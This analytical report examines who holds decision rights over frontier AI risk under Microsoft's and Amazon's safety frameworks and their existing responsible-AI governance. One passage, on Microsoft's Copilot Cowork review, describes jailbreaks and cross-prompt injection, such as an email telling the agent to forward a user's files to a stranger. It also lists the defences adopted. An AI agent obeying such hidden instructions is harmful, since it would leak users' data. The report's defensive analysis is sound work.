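# Who decides on frontier AI risk at Microsoft and Amazon: safety frameworks inside existing responsible-AI governance

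## What are the two frameworks, and what does it mean to ask who decides?

Microsoft and Amazon both develop their own large AI models, Microsoft under the name MAI and Amazon under the name Nova. Each company has published a document describing what it will do if one of these models turns out to be capable of severe harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Microsoft's document is the Frontier Governance Framework and Amazon's is the Frontier Model Safety Framework. Both companies gave the work of running their frameworks to existing executives and "responsible AI" programmes, which set rules on matters such as fairness, privacy and safety for a company's AI in general, rather than creating a new safety officer or committee. It is an open question whether this makes it easier or harder to tell who can block a dangerous model.

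A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. The term is relative, so each framework and law has to define which models count. Microsoft's framework covers any model that falls under the frontier rules of the EU, California or New York. It also covers models that Microsoft has fine-tuned (trained further) with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Amazon applies its framework to "frontier models developed by Amazon" but gives no numerical threshold for what counts as one.

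A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Microsoft and Amazon belong, explains in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* that ordinary AI risk management covers a broad range of problems, while a framework adds scrutiny for the few that could be severe, large in scale and perhaps irreversible. The core of a framework is an if-then rule. The developer describes a worrying capability in advance and tests for it, and if the tests find it, the developer holds the model back until safeguards reduce the risk. For example, Amazon will not release a model without appropriate safeguards if the model can give a moderately skilled person material help in discovering valuable new software vulnerabilities and automating attacks on them. Someone at Amazon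 has to judge what counts as "moderately skilled", "material" and "appropriate".

### The Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the earliest of these policies in September 2023, and OpenAI followed within months. Most of the others, including Microsoft's and Amazon's, stem from a summit in Seoul, where on 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists Amazon and Microsoft among the signatories. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set out when a risk would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its own thresholds. METR's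 *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve developers that had published a framework by December 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave Amazon feedback on its framework.

The commitments specify little about who decides. The sixth, according to AGORA's archive copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), requires companies to keep internal accountability and governance frameworks under review and to carry out their other promises by "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources". The text doesn't name a post or a committee, or require the decision-maker to be independent of the people who build the model. A company could keep this promise by appointing a new officer or by adding to an existing executive's duties. The seventh commitment requires companies to be open about how they carry out the other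 six, with exceptions for sensitive information. Microsoft and Amazon have therefore agreed to explain who holds which role.

Researchers treat the question of who decides as central to a safety framework. Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson (2025), in *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, name governance as one of a framework's three core areas, along with risk assessment and risk reduction. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe governance as who does what, and who verifies how it is done. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria and concluded that it was not clear who had the final decision or a veto. The median score for governance was 20%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, so some published frameworks already included clearer arrangements.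 The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the newer frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI still sometimes lacked clear decision authority. Microsoft and Amazon are not among those five companies, so the problem is not unique to them.

### The two documents

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* first appeared in February 2025, and the current text dates from February 2026. It tracks five dangers:

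- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- help with highly disruptive cyberattacks
- advanced autonomy, which is the ability to complete expert-level tasks, including AI research, without a person
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour at scale

Microsoft screens its most advanced models with general benchmarks, in what it calls the leading indicator assessment. A model that shows frontier capabilities then goes through a deeper capability assessment, which rates it low, medium, high or critical on each danger. Microsoft may release models rated low or medium with appropriate safeguards. Models rated high or critical need further review and safeguards that lower the rating to medium or below. If Microsoft finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce, it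 promises to pause both development and deployment. Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its list of dangers only in the 2026 revision, and it has not yet written risk levels for either. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes the revision as improving transparency without changing operational policy.

Amazon's framework is undated, but it comes from the weeks around the French summit of February 2025. It was still in use in late 2025, when the company relied on it throughout Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a filing with the OECD. The framework covers three dangers: the same four kinds of weapons, offensive cyber operations, and the full automation of AI research and development. Microsoft uses four levels, while Amazon sets a single Critical Capability Threshold for each danger. Amazon promises not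 to deploy a model that crosses a threshold unless appropriate safeguards are in place. This promise is narrower than Microsoft's because it covers only deployment, not development. METR counts Microsoft, but not Amazon, among the eight developers whose policies set conditions for halting development, although the promise Amazon endorsed in Seoul covered both development and deployment.

### Inherited bodies and dedicated roles

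Suppose a furniture maker starts using a highly flammable varnish. It can assign the fire risk to its existing health and safety committee or appoint a varnish safety manager. The committee is an inherited body, meaning one that existed before the new risk and took on duties for it. The manager holds a dedicated role, meaning one created for that risk. The committee knows the factory and may already have the power to stop a production line, but it has many other issues to deal with. The manager can focus on varnish but may not have the power to stop anything.

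Microsoft and Amazon both took the committee route. Microsoft describes its framework as integrated with its broader AI governance programme. That programme's senior forum is the Responsible AI Council, led by the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, but the framework's governance section does not mention the Council. Amazon writes that its framework "will be incorporated into the Amazon-wide Responsible AI Governance Program". The usual example of the other route is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member whose job is to make sure that the company's safety policy works. Few developers have anything similar. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for having a dedicated executive risk officer, and the median across the twelve companies was zero. Microsoft's framework, which they scored before its 2026 revision, got 25% for mentioning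 a related post without describing it in detail.

However, a low score on that criterion is only weak evidence that it is unclear who decides. A dedicated officer may only advise while someone else decides, and an old committee may have an explicit veto that everyone in the company understands. Finding out who decides requires examining the decisions themselves.

### Seven decision rights

A decision right is the recognised authority to settle a given question. A model passes through several decisions on its way to release, and different people can hold the right to make each one, so "Who decides?" can have more than one answer.

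| Decision right | What the holder settles | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether the framework applies to a model | A model outside the scope gets no frontier tests under the framework |
| Testing | Who runs the tests, by what methods and with how much effort | Half-hearted testing can make a dangerous model look safe |
| Rating | What the results mean when set against the thresholds | The rating determines whether extra safeguards are necessary |
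| Safeguards | Whether the protections are good enough | A model over the line can go out only if someone accepts them |
| Release | Whether the model goes out | This is the last check before the public has access |
| Halt | Whether work on a model stops before it is finished | Some risks, such as theft of the model, arise before release |
| Amendment | Whether the thresholds and procedures change | A new threshold can turn a fail into a pass |

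Release is the decision that gets most of the attention, and the one for which both companies identify a decision-maker, if loosely. Microsoft names "Executive Officers" or their delegates, and Amazon names "senior leadership". But the person who approves a release relies on the results of earlier decisions, which can determine the outcome in advance.

Microsoft's one-third rule for deciding whether a fine-tuned model is in scope, for example, depends on how much computing power went into the original model, which other companies often keep secret. Microsoft's fallback in that case is a third of 10^25 arithmetic operations. This removes some discretion, but someone still has to add up and report the computing power that Microsoft itself used. If nobody does, the executives who make the final decision may never learn that there was one to make.

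Rating a model leaves more room for judgment. Under Microsoft's weapons thresholds for known threats, a model is rated medium if it gives "some assistance" to an expert, and high if it gives "meaningful uplift" to someone with an ordinary science education. ("Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using the model.) No number separates the two levels. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as a source of flexibility while the science is young. That is a fair point, but the flexibility also gives power to whoever applies the thresholds. A model rated medium skips the further review that a high rating would bring.

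Whoever can amend a framework can relax a rule that the people applying it would have enforced. This power is easy to overlook because nobody uses it on a particular model. Stelling and colleagues found cases in which developers had revised their frameworks in ways that made commitments weaker or less specific, without a clear justification.

### Five tests of clarity

The five tests below assess how clearly a company has assigned each of these rights. The tests are this report's own. No law or standard prescribes them as a set, although the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also asks signatories to define responsibilities at every level of the organisation. The tests measure whether an outsider can tell who decides, not whether the decisions are good, so a company could pass all five with thresholds set far too high. They also cover only published text, so a company may fail them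 even if its internal documents name every post.

The text should name a specific role, such as "Chief Security Officer", that one identifiable person holds at any given time. "Senior leadership" is too vague because it could mean three people or thirty. The text doesn't need to give the person's name, which would soon go out of date.

A defined event or result should force the decision. Microsoft's rule that it screens in-scope models at least every six months is a good example. Phrases such as "as appropriate" and "may consider" don't meet this standard, because whoever holds the right to decide can keep saying it isn't time yet. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers used such wording for important actions, including pausing development.

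There should be one final approver, a person or body that must approve a release and can stop it by refusing. A committee qualifies if it decides as a body. A list of people who each "review" a model does not, however senior they are, because a review may produce only a comment that everyone else ignores. Delegation is harder to judge because it is normal in a large company, but if the text allows an unnamed delegate to sign, readers cannot tell how junior the approver could be.

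The decision-maker should be independent of the team building the model. That team has a launch date to meet and work to protect, and it may, in good faith, view its own model too favorably. Some decision rights may be independent while others are not. For example, outside experts might run the tests while the head of the product group decides what the results mean. Independence is also a matter of degree, since the builders and approvers in any company eventually report to the same chief executive.

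Finally, a framework should have a rule for settling disagreements. Suppose the testers rate a model's risk as high and the product group rates it as medium a week before launch. The rule might be that the stricter rating stands, that the chief executive decides, or that the model doesn't ship until both sides agree. Any of these would be enough. Without a rule, the outcome depends on who has more influence in the company at the time, and outsiders can't work that out from the framework.

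## What do Microsoft's Responsible AI Council and Office of Responsible AI do?

Microsoft was deciding which AI products to release, limit or refuse years before it wrote a framework for frontier models. The Responsible AI Council, a group of senior executives, sets the direction of this work. The Office of Responsible AI writes the company's rules and examines the hardest cases, and employees called "champions" apply the rules inside the product groups. The Office has the clearest formal power over individual products. In at least three public documents, Microsoft describes the Council without giving it a vote or a veto on releases.

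### From Aether to the Office of Responsible AI

Microsoft's responsible-AI governance began with a committee called Aether, short for AI, Ethics, and Effects in Engineering and Research. Microsoft set it up in 2017, according to an interview with Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer. On an undated training page, Microsoft describes Aether as an advisory body with six working groups. Another Microsoft document lists the groups' subjects, which include bias, reliability and "sensitive uses" of AI such as facial recognition.

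Aether had no formal veto, but its advice could stop a project if the people who made the decision accepted it. According to *Presentation (2018) on Aether Committee, with slide*, a page on the website of the Microsoft scientist Eric Horvitz, reviews by the sensitive-uses group led the company to turn down some customer engagements and put limits on others.

In 2019 Aether helped create the Office of Responsible AI. Crampton, previously Aether's chief counsel, went on to lead the Office, which took over the Sensitive Uses reviews and made them more formal. Aether continued to provide research and advice. Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview*, a compliance page for customers, credits Aether's researchers with keeping the programme up to date through "thought leadership".

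The first version of the Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft's internal rulebook for building AI, also dates from 2019. The Office wrote the Standard with Aether's experts and updated it in 2022. The 2022 version turned broad principles such as fairness into requirements for product teams. Each team had to fill in an Impact Assessment, a form describing the system, its purpose and the harm it might do. The answers showed whether the system fell into a category that needed closer attention.

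Software that claims to read people's emotions was one of the cases behind the 2022 version of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard. Experts had told the company that scientists don't agree on what an emotion is and that inferences about emotions don't carry over well between regions and groups of people. Microsoft (2022) said it would carefully analyse every such system. The Standard would require evidence that the system worked, and the Sensitive Uses process would handle high-impact cases.

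### What the Council can and cannot do

Brad Smith and Kevin Scott have led the Council since at least May 2023, when Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (2023) reported on its role. The other members are corporate vice presidents, a senior executive rank, from engineering, sales and the other parts of the business. Microsoft's 2026 transparency report mentions "quarterly oversight meetings with our Responsible AI Council". This could mean that the Council meets only four times a year, or that these are separate meetings where top management checks the Council's work.

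On its compliance page, Microsoft calls the Council a "forum" in which business leaders and representatives from research, policy and engineering discuss the biggest challenges in AI and "drive progress" on policies and processes. A Microsoft article about its own IT department describes the Office as the compass and says the Council "has its hands on the steering wheel", but the powers the article then lists are leadership, strategic guidance, and executive support and sponsorship. A sponsor can find money and staff for a safety programme or settle a dispute between two divisions. Neither description gives the Council a recognised right to refuse a release.

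The timetable also makes it unlikely that the Council approves ordinary releases. Microsoft's teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI cases for review between July 2025 and June 2026, or about 600 per quarter. A committee of vice presidents that met quarterly could review only a few of them. Frontier models are much rarer, so the Council could consider each one, but it would need extra meetings whenever a model was ready between scheduled meetings.

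On the undated training page, Microsoft names the Senior Leadership Team, not the Council, as the final decision-maker for "the most sensitive, novel, and significant AI development and deployment matters", which would surely include a dangerous frontier model. However, the page appears to describe an older arrangement, because it lists the leadership team, the Office and Aether as the three central bodies and omits the Council. The compliance page is more recent, since it links to the 2025 transparency report, but it is less specific. It says only that responsibility starts with the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and "cascades" through the senior leadership team.

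The Council probably has more influence than these descriptions suggest, because few vice presidents will insist on launching a product that both Microsoft's president and its chief technology officer object to. But that influence comes from the two men's jobs and would remain if the Council disappeared. Scott is also executive vice president of AI, so one of the Council's two leaders has a direct interest in the company's AI development.

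### The Office and the champions

The Office of Responsible AI is a permanent staff that sets company-wide policy, defines who does what, helps teams follow the rules, reviews sensitive cases and works on public policy. The reviews give it a say over particular products, and the company-wide policy can settle many cases before anyone submits them.

The strongest example is the list of Restricted Uses, which lets the Office block whole classes of product in advance. Microsoft explains in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), filed with the OECD, that the Office defines these uses and updates them periodically. The restrictions typically limit development or deployment, but Microsoft cannot deploy an outside company's AI application at all if its use falls in a restricted category.

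The Office can require safeguards for Sensitive Uses. The 2022 Standard required teams to report such systems to the Office and to "follow any additional requirements resulting from a Sensitive Uses review". If the Office told a team to add human approval before its software could reject a job applicant, for example, the team would have to comply or drop the feature. A requirement that the team couldn't meet would therefore stop the release, even if the Office never formally refused it. The Standard also required teams to check their systems against the definitions of Sensitive Uses at least once a year, because a harmless product can acquire a sensitive use after launch.

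Most products that reach the Office's specialists pass through the champions first. Every division has a corporate vice president and a division lead for responsible AI, who connect the division to the Council. Below them, each organisation within the division has one or more lead champions and a team of other champions. Champions answer developers' questions and review Impact Assessments. Microsoft's training page says that managers nominate them to do this on top of a full-time job, and that they focus on "informing decision-makers, instead of policing". They are close enough to a project to spot problems early, but they may also work for the managers who want to launch it.

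The article on Microsoft's IT department describes how the parts work together. An engineering team registers a new AI system in an internal tool during the design phase, describes it and names the champion who should review it. Certain answers, such as a plan to publish the tool outside the company, trigger further requirements. Before launch, the team completes a longer release assessment covering the data, possible harms and safeguards. Specialists from the Office, security, privacy and other teams join in if the system involves generative AI or a sensitive use. The department had more than 80 AI projects under way, including an agent that tells employees which campus restaurant is serving a particular dish.

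Microsoft writes that a project can go live if it "clears all the requirements and reviews." This describes approval as the completion of a series of steps, with no person who must give final approval. That is sensible for low-stakes decisions but works less well when reviewers disagree, because the article doesn't explain whose view prevails.

The board of directors sits above these bodies. Microsoft writes in the same article that the Office "reports into" the board. According to the 2026 transparency report, responsible-AI leaders regularly engage with the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee to keep it informed.

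### A Sensitive Uses review: Copilot Cowork

Three criteria can make a product a Sensitive Use. The first is a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as with a system that prioritises access to healthcare. The others are a risk of significant physical or psychological injury and a threat to human rights. Both intended use and foreseeable misuse count.

Some cases used to go to Aether. *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a Microsoft training page, describes the procedure with a face recognition example. An employee submits the proposed uses through a central intake tool. A champion gathers the facts with the Office and the team involved, then looks for earlier decisions on similar cases to guide the new one. If there is no precedent, or the case needs more expertise, the champion takes it to Aether's Sensitive Uses Working Group.

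A more recent example is Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that Microsoft released in 2026. It carries out tasks in a user's Microsoft 365 account, such as sending emails with attachments and scheduling meetings. Microsoft sent it for a Sensitive Uses review "because of Cowork's agentic capabilities". None of the three criteria mentions agents, so someone must have judged that a program that can act on a user's behalf could cause one of the listed harms. The judgment seems reasonable, but it shows that the criteria leave room for interpretation.

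The Sensitive Uses team and Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, identified the main risks. One was a jailbreak, in which a user words a request to get around the safeguards. Another was cross-prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. An email might contain text telling Cowork to forward the user's files to a stranger. The reviewers also listed harmful content and inaccurate or unreliable results.

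The team building Cowork then ran the evaluations. Microsoft reports that the evaluations showed "a higher degree of resistance", but gives no figures and doesn't say what the comparison was. The AI Red Team is independent of the product teams, according to Microsoft's OECD filing. Outsiders helped to choose what to test, but at least some of the results came from developers testing their own product.

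Several safeguards followed:

- Cowork asks for explicit approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user's original instructions already gave permission.
- It can reach only the data and functions that the user can already reach.
- It refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance or to profile people by protected characteristics.
- It treats outside data with caution and warns the user about suspected injection attempts.
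- It labels its output so that recipients know an AI helped to produce it.

Microsoft first released Cowork in late March 2026 to customers in its Frontier program, which offers early access to new features and is unrelated to the Frontier Governance Framework. It made Cowork generally available in June, after the team had collected feedback from those customers. The company also published an "application card" on Cowork's uses and limitations.

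This fairly detailed public account of a corporate safety review covers who identified the risks, who tested for them and what changed. It doesn't identify who judged the safeguards sufficient or who approved either stage of the release.

Cowork was one of more than 450 Sensitive Uses cases between July 2025 and June 2026. The programme has handled over 1,900 since 2019, so nearly a quarter of them came in that year. More than 30% of the year's cases involved agents or other forms of autonomy, and nearly 30% were custom products for particular customers. Generative AI cases were much more numerous, at about ten per working day. To handle that volume, Microsoft has employees answer a few factual questions about their product, and software then assigns the relevant requirements. Microsoft has added quality control to catch wrong answers, which could leave a risky product with too few requirements.

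These figures count submissions. Microsoft presents them without saying how many products the reviewers rejected, delayed or sent back for changes. It could report the same workload whether reviewers refused one product in ten or none.

### New technologies and the restructured Standard

In 2025 the Office launched the Emerging Technologies programme to look at new capabilities before formal policy covers them. Microsoft says the programme examines "frontier AI capabilities", but its examples are assistants that remember information between conversations and agents that operate a computer. The Frontier Governance Framework covers much rarer dangers, such as help with building a nerve agent. The programme gives early guidance to the teams developing the new capabilities, and some of it can later become a requirement in the Standard. Microsoft doesn't describe the programme as a further stage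 of approval.

Microsoft also restructured the Standard over the year to mid-2026, after issuing separate requirements for generative AI in 2023 and further guidance in 2024 and 2025. The new version has one chapter for AI that the company develops and another for outside applications that it deploys. The developer chapter distinguishes between models, platforms on which customers build, and finished applications. Each category has core requirements that always apply and "scenario requirements" that apply only in certain situations. These scenarios include frontier models, agentic AI, and "sensitive interactions", such as open-ended conversations in which a user might become emotionally attached to a chatbot.

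A team building a new language model would start with the core requirement to "know" its technology, which means working out which capabilities or uses call for extra precautions. If the model is powerful enough to count as a frontier model, the frontier requirements apply. If it is also designed to act as an agent, the requirements for agents apply too. The strictest measures include those for systems with the most significant cyber capabilities, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), the company's announcement of its transparency report.

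Microsoft's accounts of the result differ slightly. A web summary of the *Responsible AI Transparency Report* says the new Standard "integrates previously standalone policies". The full report still treats the Frontier Governance Framework as a separate policy, and says that teams following the Standard will "arrive at the same expectations". The full report's account is more precise, because although an engineer can work from the Standard alone, the framework keeps its own text and final approvers, the "Executive Officers".

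This is the most concrete link between Microsoft's older governance and its frontier policy. It brings frontier models into the assessments and tools that product teams already use, which should make teams less likely to forget a test. It also fills a gap in the Sensitive Uses criteria, which focus on what people will do with a product. A general-purpose model has no single use, and its most dangerous ability may be one that nobody intended to sell. But the new structure mainly sets out what teams must do. Microsoft consulted widely on it, with more than 80 employees from over 30 teams helping to write it, but this doesn't show who had to approve the text.

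### Changes since September 2026

The same people still appear to lead the system. Smith, who co-leads the Council, was still vice chair and president on 24 September 2026, when *Internal memos* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Microsoft was moving its communications department under him. This adds another large responsibility to his job. There have been no reports of Scott or Crampton leaving.

More has changed one level down. On 1 October, Stiffler (2026) reported in *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky* that Lee and Roslansky were leaving. Lee used to run Microsoft Research, which contributes scientists to the responsible-AI programme, and Roslansky oversaw LinkedIn and Microsoft Office. According to Millward (2026), in *Microsoft's Ryan Roslansky To Exit, Copilot Maker Shifts Leadership*, three other executives now report to Charles Lamanna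 and Jacob Andreou, the heads of Microsoft's Copilot business. Microsoft describes the Council's ordinary members by rank, not name, so outsiders can't tell whether any of these moves changed its membership.

A new code of conduct may matter more than the departures. On 14 September Microsoft AI, the division that builds the MAI models, opened a public consultation on a draft code for them, *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the draft runs to 37 pages and focuses on keeping humans in control of highly capable AI. Microsoft intends it to guide model development from 2027. The developers of its most advanced models will then have their own division's code to follow as well as the Office's Standard and the Frontier Governance Framework.

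## Who approves a frontier model under Microsoft's framework?

Microsoft gives the final decision on releasing a frontier model to "Executive Officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance program (or their delegates)", but doesn't say who these people are. In the February 2026 text of the Frontier Governance Framework, Microsoft also doesn't specify who makes most of the earlier decisions, often writing only that "we" will do something. The governance section mentions neither the Responsible AI Council nor the Office of Responsible AI.

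| Step | What someone has to decide | Who decides, according to Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether the framework covers the model | No one named |
| Leading indicator assessment | Whether the model shows frontier capabilities | No one named |
| Deeper capability assessment | How to test for each danger, and how hard to try | No one named |
| Outside testers | Whether to involve them | Internal experts independent of the development team |
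| Rating | Whether each danger is low, medium, high or critical | No one named |
| Safeguards | Which protections the model needs | No one named |
| Retesting | Whether the protections have lowered the rating | No one named |
| Pause | Whether to stop development and deployment | "We" |
| Recommendation | Whether to propose release | No one named |
| Release | Whether to approve the recommendation | Executive Officers or their delegates |
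| Changes to the framework | Whether to adopt them | No one named, but the Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews them first |

### Which models are in scope

To decide whether the framework applies to a model, someone now mainly has to judge whether the model meets the legal definitions in the EU, California or New York rules. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual filing with US regulators, describes how business teams manage the company's compliance programmes for regulation in general, with help from lawyers and reviews by internal auditors. If Microsoft handles the frontier rules the same way, the part of the company that built a model may have the first say on whether the framework covers it.

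The framework covers other companies' models only under the one-third rule for fine-tuning. This is a large exclusion because Microsoft has a long-term partnership with OpenAI and tells investors that its AI strategy depends in part on outside suppliers of models. If another company trained a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 2 × 10^25, so Microsoft could use 10^25 operations to adapt the model and stay outside the framework. If Microsoft put the model into Copilot unchanged, the Executive Officers would have nothing to approve under the framework, however capable the model was. The product would still go through the company's ordinary responsible-AI reviews.

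When Microsoft doesn't know the original figure, the rule uses a fallback of about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Using the fallback would make the rule six times stricter for the model above, but laxer for a much smaller original model.

Microsoft almost certainly means the legal test to cover only its own models, since it writes in an appendix that the framework "governs first party frontier model development at Microsoft". Read literally, the test could also cover other companies' models, because it applies to "any model" within the scope of the laws.

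### Screening and testing

The leading indicator assessment measures general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, planning and advanced software engineering, that Microsoft regards as precursors of the dangerous ones. Microsoft runs it during and after pre-training (the long first phase of training), after post-training (later refinement) and before deployment. The benchmarks must be ones on which the best models typically score below 70%, because a test that every good model passes can't show which is most capable. Someone therefore has to replace the benchmarks as models improve, and the choice of benchmarks affects which models stand out.

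A model that shows "frontier capabilities" moves on to the deeper capability assessment. The 2025 version of the framework defined the term as a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one general ability, or performance beyond the frontier in most of them. The 2026 version keeps the trigger but drops the definition. The people who read the benchmark results now decide what counts, and if they decide that a model doesn't qualify, nobody rates its dangers. The change could bring in fewer models, or it could bring in more, since a model that only matched its best competitors wouldn't have met the old definition.

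In the deeper assessment, testers try to find the most a model can do. They might fine-tune it on the dangerous task, connect it to useful tools or have several copies work together, using resources similar to a realistic attacker's. They record their assumptions, methods and results, and any doubts about the tests' validity. Stelling and colleagues gave the 2025 version of Microsoft's framework 75% for its account of these methods, but noted that it lacked numbers. Without numbers, people outside the company can't easily tell when the testers have tried hard enough.

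Microsoft is clearer about who decides whether to involve outside testers. It gives that decision to internal experts "who are independent from the model development team". This is the only decision about a model that Microsoft requires people independent of the developers to make, and the requirement is new. In 2025 Microsoft promised only to involve outside experts "as appropriate". The change makes it harder for developers to keep outsiders away from a model that might embarrass them. But the independent experts decide only whether outsiders take part, and the outsiders might do no more than review tests that Microsoft has already run.

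These experts might come from Microsoft's independent AI Red Team, but this is a guess. Microsoft could also use outside experts. In the year to mid-2026, it worked with ten firms that have general expertise in AI risk and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It also has testing agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Microsoft gives these figures for its AI technologies as a whole, so they don't show how often outsiders tested a model under the framework.

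After testing, a model gets a separate rating for each danger. Microsoft lets whoever assigns the rating consider circumstances outside the model as well as how its test results compare with a threshold. They can consider how much help the model gives beyond existing tools, including open-weight models, which anyone can download. A model could therefore get a lower rating because a competitor has already released something similar.

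The raters can also consider "potential system-level mitigations", meaning protections in the product built around the model. This is strange for a score that Microsoft calls "pre-mitigation". If the raters expect a filter to block dangerous requests, they could rate a model medium even if it would rate high without the filter. The framework's wording allows this, though Microsoft may not intend it.

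### Two hypothetical models

Suppose Microsoft tests two new models, Alder and Birch, for their ability to help with cyberattacks. Alder can help a beginner pick likely targets and plan a simple phishing campaign, which uses fraudulent messages to trick people into giving up their passwords, but it can't carry out the campaign. This is close to Microsoft's description of medium risk. Birch is high risk because it can find several unknown flaws in widely used software and combine them into an attack that a moderately skilled person could use to shut down a hospital's network.

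Birch needs stronger protections and "further review" by people Microsoft doesn't identify. The developers train it to refuse dangerous requests and add filters. These limit what users can get from Birch, but they don't remove its abilities, and someone who stole its weights (the numbers that define a trained model) could run it without the filters. Microsoft therefore requires high-risk models to have security that can withstand most cybercrime groups and insiders, including encryption and tight limits on access to the weights. Testers then evaluate Birch again. If they can still get a working attack out of it, the team has to improve the protections and repeat the tests. If Birch's risk rating drops to medium, someone writes a recommendation to release it, and the Executive Officers or their delegates decide.

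It is less clear who approves Alder. Microsoft's threshold tables allow low- and medium-risk models to be deployed "in line with Responsible AI Program requirements", which suggests that Alder needs only the company's ordinary checks. The governance section partly supports this reading. Whoever writes the recommendation must argue that a model "has been adequately mitigated to low or medium risk level", which makes most sense if the model started higher. But the section covers the documentation of capability assessments in general, with no exception for models that were medium-risk from the start. Alder has been through such an assessment, so on this reading it needs executive approval too.

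Microsoft doesn't say plainly which reading is right. The first fits the tables better, since they contrast "deployment allowed" for some models with "further review" for others. Microsoft's OECD filing from April 2025 draws the same contrast and doesn't mention executive approval for either group. The second reading would be safer, and would take little of the executives' time if few models reached the deeper assessment.

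The difference matters because, if only models like Birch go to the executives, whoever rates a model also decides whether the executives see it. The thresholds for cyberattacks are as loose as those for weapons. Microsoft's medium level covers planning an attack "but not execution", and its high level starts at "highly disruptive or destructive" attacks. Suppose Alder could run the phishing campaign by itself and steal a few hundred passwords from a small business. That goes beyond planning but is hardly an attack on critical infrastructure, so it falls between the two levels. A cautious rater would choose high and send Alder for further review, while another might choose medium and leave it to the ordinary programme. The framework has no rule for settling the disagreement.

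### What the executives decide

The recommendation has to show that the model's risk is low or medium once the safeguards are in place, that its marginal benefits outweigh any remaining risk, and that the safeguards and documentation allow Microsoft to deploy it in a "secure and trustworthy manner". The first point is mostly technical. The second requires someone to judge how much Birch is worth to its users and how much risk the public should bear for it. Senior executives are a reasonable choice for this because they are responsible for the whole company, although their responsibility for its revenue may also give them a reason to favor deployment.

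The executives have final approval and can reject a recommendation even if the testers consider the model safe enough. But Microsoft doesn't give them the power to waive the first condition, so on paper they couldn't release Birch while its rating was still high. Microsoft refers to the executives in the plural but doesn't say whether they must all agree or one can approve a model alone.

Loss of control and harmful manipulation don't fit the procedure. They still have no risk levels, so nobody can show that a model is "low or medium" on either. The executives would have to accept other evidence or leave those risks out of the decision.

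They also have to assess whether the recommendation reflects a "good faith attempt to determine the ultimate capabilities of the model". This guards against half-hearted testing. Birch might have looked like Alder if its testers had given it no tools and only one attempt at each task. Because executives have to make this assessment, they can't simply blame the testers if they approve such a result.

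However, the executives' main evidence of good faith is the documentation that comes with the recommendation, and the people under scrutiny may have written it. Microsoft doesn't promise the executives their own investigator or a second set of tests. They could ask for more testing, starting with the assumptions and doubts that the testers noted.

The same duties pass to the delegates, and the framework is weakest on this point. Microsoft sets no minimum rank for delegates and doesn't require them to be independent of the developers. The head of the division that built Birch could approve it as a delegate without breaking the framework's rules. Delegation could also improve the decision, because a specialist who has spent a week with the test results may notice a problem that a busy executive would miss. Outsiders can't tell which kind of delegate Microsoft would choose, or whether the Executive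 Officers would hear about a model before their delegate approved it.

### Who are the Executive Officers?

Microsoft capitalises the term "Executive Officers" but doesn't define it. In its annual filing, Microsoft lists six "executive officers" as of 29 July 2026:

- Satya Nadella, chairman and chief executive
- Judson Althoff, chief executive of the commercial business
- Amy Coleman, chief human resources officer
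- Amy Hood, chief financial officer
- Takeshi Numoto, chief marketing officer
- Brad Smith, vice chair and president

If the framework uses the term in the same sense, the approvers would probably be Smith and Nadella, the two people on the list who appear to be "responsible for Microsoft's AI governance program". Smith co-leads the Responsible AI Council, and Microsoft says that adherence to its responsible-AI principles starts with Nadella. The company's main descriptions of the programme give no such role to the heads of finance, marketing or human resources. Kevin Scott, the Council's other leader, and Natasha Crampton, the Chief Responsible AI Officer, are not on the list, so under this reading either could approve a model only as a delegate.

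The term may be looser than that. It could mean Smith and Scott as leaders of the Council, or include the Council's corporate vice presidents, whom Microsoft described in 2025 as "accountable executives" for their own groups' compliance. If it includes them, a vice president whose group built a model might also be one of its approvers.

All of these identifications are inferences, because Microsoft says only that the approvers are executives responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates. Smith is the most likely candidate because he fits both the strict and the looser meanings of the term. The Council could influence a decision through him, but the framework doesn't require the approvers to consult it.

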